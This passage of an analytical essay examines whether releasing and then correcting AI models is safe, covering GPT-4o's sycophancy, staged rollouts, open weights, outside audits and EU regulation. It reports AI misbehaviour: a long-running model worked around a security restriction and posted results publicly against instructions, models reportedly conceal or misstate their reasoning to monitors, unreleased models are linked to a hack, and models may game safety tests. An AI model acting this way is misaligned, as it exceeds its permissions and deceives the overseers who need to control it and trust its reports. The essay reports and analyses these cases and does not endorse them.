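Other problems could have hidden part of the effect. About 19% of those who completed the 14-day study did not fully keep to the break. The results also exclude people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and these people may depend on it most. The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not vary with their daily time on ChatGPT, as would be expected if every extra minute made people lonelier.

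The experiment took place between May and July 2026, long after OpenAI withdrew HH. It also compared using AI with stopping, so it cannot separate the effects of flattery from those of having an assistant answer questions people might otherwise ask one another.

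## When is releasing and correcting not enough?

When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could withdraw it within days because users complained loudly and an older version was still available. Releasing a product and then correcting it works well in those conditions, but badly when the harm is permanent, appears late or stays hidden. Some AI models also cannot be withdrawn once released. These limits matter especially for AI labs, because OpenAI presents release and correction as a way to make AI safe as well as to improve its products.

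### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each one to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It explained its reasoning in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, as a sudden leap. A lab that expects a leap should treat today's models with more caution than they seem to need, and OpenAI says this is why it first held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

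The argument has three premises: real use reveals problems that tests miss, gradual release keeps those problems small, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI had already made the last point in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that people and lawmakers should experience AI's benefits and drawbacks while the stakes are still fairly low. If all three hold, a lab that hides its models until they seem perfect will learn less, and the world will face a bigger shock later.

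OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones and says it may restrict a dangerous model to trusted users. In a later statement of its principles, OpenAI adds that iterative deployment is not meant to be its only safety strategy.

### What real use reveals

There is good evidence that real use exposes faults, including the bugs that Claude's users noticed before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in ways no test had covered when OpenAI gave it to some of its staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a security restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. In one task, it was told to post its results only on an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions and then posted the results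 on a public website.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks a series of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the misses to be minor. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such failures, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure.

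OpenAI says this experience supports iterative deployment. The experience is a good reason to watch a model do real work before trusting it, but a much weaker reason to release it to the public early, since OpenAI found these failures when a limited group of staff used the model.

Real use also reveals a problem only if somebody can see it. Suppose a lab tries 10,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers. If p is the true rate of dangerous answers and n is the number of conversations, the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is:

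(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The true rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 10,000. With 100 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 30,000 dangerous answers, many of them given in private to people who don't recognise the danger.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers' protection against chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Classifiers are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anyone who used the gap to get dangerous information would have had no reason to report it.

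Some models may even hide problems. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, months of apparently good behaviour could make a lab more confident without good reason.

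### Harm that comes late or is permanent

A staged rollout limits harm only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. Suppose a lab gives a new chatbot to 1% of its 100 million users for a week, to 10% for another week, and then to everyone. If the harm takes 60 days to appear, all 100 million people will have had the chatbot for at least 46 days by the time the first signs appear. To protect the other 99 million, the first stage would have to last two months.

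Several possible effects of chatbots are at least this slow. Besides loneliness and dependence, Mitchell and colleagues list the loss of skills when people let a chatbot think for them, gradual changes in what people believe, and addictive use. They compare the loss of skills to the way satellite navigation can make people worse at finding their own way. Switching the chatbot back to an older version would not immediately restore a lost skill.

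Other harms are permanent from the start. OpenAI quickly took down what its long-running model had posted, but other people had already seen the method it described and used it in their own work. The method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but removing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained someone's medical records.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, takes this objection to its extreme in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI argues that if AI far more capable than people has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. Suppose each of 50 releases had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable disaster. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. A lab could learn from an ordinary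 failure and make the remaining releases safer, but nobody could do that after an unrecoverable disaster.

OpenAI's best answer is that a dangerous tendency should first appear in a weaker model, where it does little damage. Its long-running model fits that pattern. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its own analysis, that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. If they do, a small step between releases could bring a large increase in danger.

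MIRI's advice also has weaknesses. A lab that waits does not stop its competitors, and developers may need to build very capable models to learn how to control them.

### How much doubt should stop a launch?

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the company put the burden of proof, arguing that its reasoning subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

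A simple calculation shows when that would be reasonable. Let p be the probability that a model does serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of delaying a model that would have been fine. If a delay would let the lab find and fix the problem, it should delay when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If the harm would be as bad as the delay, the lab should delay only when harm is more likely than not, but if the harm would be 99 times as bad, a 1% chance of it is enough to justify delaying. Releasing first and checking later therefore makes sense for a chatbot that might be a little slow, but when the possible harm is severe and permanent, a lab that waits for clear evidence will usually act too late.

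### Has society had time to adapt?

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The EU did not place it under its strictest rules for online services until 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had released and replaced several generations of models before the EU's decision.

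People's use of ChatGPT changed faster than OpenAI's launch tests did. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

Even some developers now doubt that they can keep up. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September 2026 that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Mills also reports that Sam Altman praised a proposal for industry-wide limits. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Gradual release gives society time to adapt only if the releases are far enough apart, and a lab with competitors can't decide that spacing alone.

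### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because the model ran on servers it controlled. Some other models have weights that anyone can download, which are the numbers that determine how a model responds. Once people have copies, the developer can't roll them back, see how people use them or make anyone install a fix. People can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. OpenAI accepts that a lab should take such retraining into account before it shares a model's weights.

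If the flattering GPT-4o had been downloadable, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the old copies would still have worked. Some companies would probably have kept them in their products. Giving the weights to 1% of users first would not have helped much either, because those users could have passed them on.

A lab can still release a model in stages. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting with the smallest, which gave it time to look for misuse before sharing the most capable version. A lab could also run a model on its own servers for some months before making it downloadable.

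Downloadable models have advantages too. Independent researchers can study the same version for years and compare later ones with it. Users don't lose a model they rely on, as GPT-4o's admirers did, and the developer can't make their copy more flattering with an update they didn't ask for. But these advantages don't help if a version turns out to be dangerous, so the developer has to find the most serious problems before release.

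### Does keeping a model in the lab make it safe?

According to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Staff are debating whether to use future models only internally, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones. Mills's sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how widely their colleagues share these views.

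Keeping a model internal prevents some harms. A chatbot can't flatter people who have no access to it, and criminals can't sign up to use it. Internal use gives less protection against a model that acts against its developers' wishes, because staff still give it real work. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident led to a US Senate hearing, where METR's president gave evidence (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

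An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In its risk report, Anthropic argues that for some kinds of misbehaviour by its models, use inside the company is more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than use by customers.

Withholding a model also has drawbacks. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. OpenAI argues that people need capable models quickly to protect open-source software and critical infrastructure from attack. A lab could release only what a model produces, such as a proof or a repaired program. Outsiders would get some of the benefits, but they could not look for the model's faults.

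### Which checks catch which harms?

An A/B test measures how users respond on average over a few weeks. Labs need other checks for harms that users like, harms that are rare and harms that take longer to appear.

| Check | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-blocking evaluation | A known fault that users enjoy, such as flattery | Covers only faults that somebody thought to test for |
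| Expert veto | An unfamiliar fault that no test covers | Experts can be wrong |
| Long holdout | Harm that builds up over months | Most users already have the change |
| Incident monitoring | Rare and severe cases | Somebody has usually suffered harm first |
| Outside review | Mistakes in the company's own reasoning | The company controls what reviewers see |

An evaluation can block a launch only if the company sets a limit beforehand. The evaluation then works like a guardrail metric for the model's answers.

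An expert veto would have been the most useful check in April 2025, because OpenAI's testers already had doubts. Vetoes would also block some good changes, since experts often misjudge what users want. A company could block fewer of them by making the veto temporary, so that it delays a launch only until someone has built a test for the suspected fault.

Holdouts and incident monitoring begin after release. They can shorten a harm or help prevent the next one, but they come too late if the harm is permanent or the model can be downloaded. In those cases, the lab has to rely on evaluations, experts and outside reviewers before release.

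### What OpenAI promised after GPT-4o

In May 2025 OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to expert testers and announce even subtle updates. It planned to let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase.

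OpenAI did start to measure sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would also add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

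These figures come from OpenAI, which had also used sycophancy scores as a reward when it trained GPT-5. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scoring system recognises. Outside psychiatrists reported partly favourable findings, which provide some independent support.

There is less evidence that these checks can stop a launch. OpenAI paused its long-running model in 2026 because of how it behaved, but only staff were using that model. OpenAI's harder promise was to hold back an update that users liked in an A/B test, and it describes no case of doing so in the system card or in its account of the pause. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

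### What outside reviewers can see

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's reviewers agreed, as a best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

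Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither.

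METR got much more access for its next assessment, but it could publish less of what it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without that evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement.

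METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A threshold is much less useful if neither the lab nor its reviewer can tell whether a model has crossed it.

Outside review can still improve a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, found that the evidence did not adequately support one of the report's conclusions, and expected the company to revise the public version. The deeper problem is that the science is young. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that models may have learned to do well on the tests companies use.

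### Experiments without consent

Most people in an A/B test don't know they are in one. The best-known dispute about this concerns an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. For one group, Facebook hid a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, a share of those that contained negative words. Each group had its own control group, for which Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

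Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. In their own posts, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Because the study counted words, it could not show whether people felt differently or only matched their friends' tone.

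Many people were angry that Facebook had tried to change users' emotions without asking them. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but few users could have guessed that it covered this. Facebook also made no attempt to exclude people with depression. The journal later published a statement of concern that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out, though it noted that a private company did not have to follow the US rules for research on people. The effect was tiny, but Facebook could not rely on that beforehand, because the experiment was meant to measure it.

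Defenders of the study reply that Facebook's ordinary ranking also hides posts and affects people's moods. If the company changes the ranking without a test, the change reaches everyone, still without their consent, and nobody learns its effects. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often disapprove of a test that compares two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone.

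This reply is convincing when a company doesn't know which of two versions is better and might reasonably launch either, but less so for the Facebook study, which hid cheerful posts to answer a research question. Bing's deliberately worse search results raise the same issue, and so would a test of a chatbot that its developers already suspect of feeding delusions. Consent matters most in such cases. OpenAI's planned alpha phase would use consenting volunteers, but they may be keener on new models than other users, so their reactions are a less reliable guide to everyone else's.

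### A legal duty to look before launching

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online services to consider possible harms in advance, rather than ask every user for consent. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess serious risks to society at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The company does the assessment itself and does not need permission to launch, but auditors and the European Commission can examine its work later.

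The Commission used this rule against TikTok in April 2024. TikTok had launched a new app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. The app gave people points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened a case because it suspected that TikTok had launched the app without properly assessing its risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August it made a legally binding promise to withdraw them from the EU permanently, and the Commission closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law.

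Paying people to watch videos would almost certainly raise engagement in an A/B test, so the result would have given TikTok little reason to stop. The DSA also required TikTok to consider addiction, but that did not prevent the launch, and the rewards stopped only after the Commission stepped in. Regulators can't react this quickly to every feature.

The duty applies to chatbots only in part. The Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, but search is only one of its uses. For example, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the rules probably cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

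OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think a broader reading could include the chat function. The decision will let approved outside researchers request OpenAI's data to study such risks, so these researchers would depend less on the company's own account.

An update like the one in April 2025 would be a difficult case because it changed how ChatGPT talked to people, not how it searched. OpenAI would have to assess such an update before launch only if the chat function counts as a related system and the change seems likely to have a critical impact. But the European Commission includes users' mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must assess from January 2027, and fines can reach 6% of a company's global revenue.
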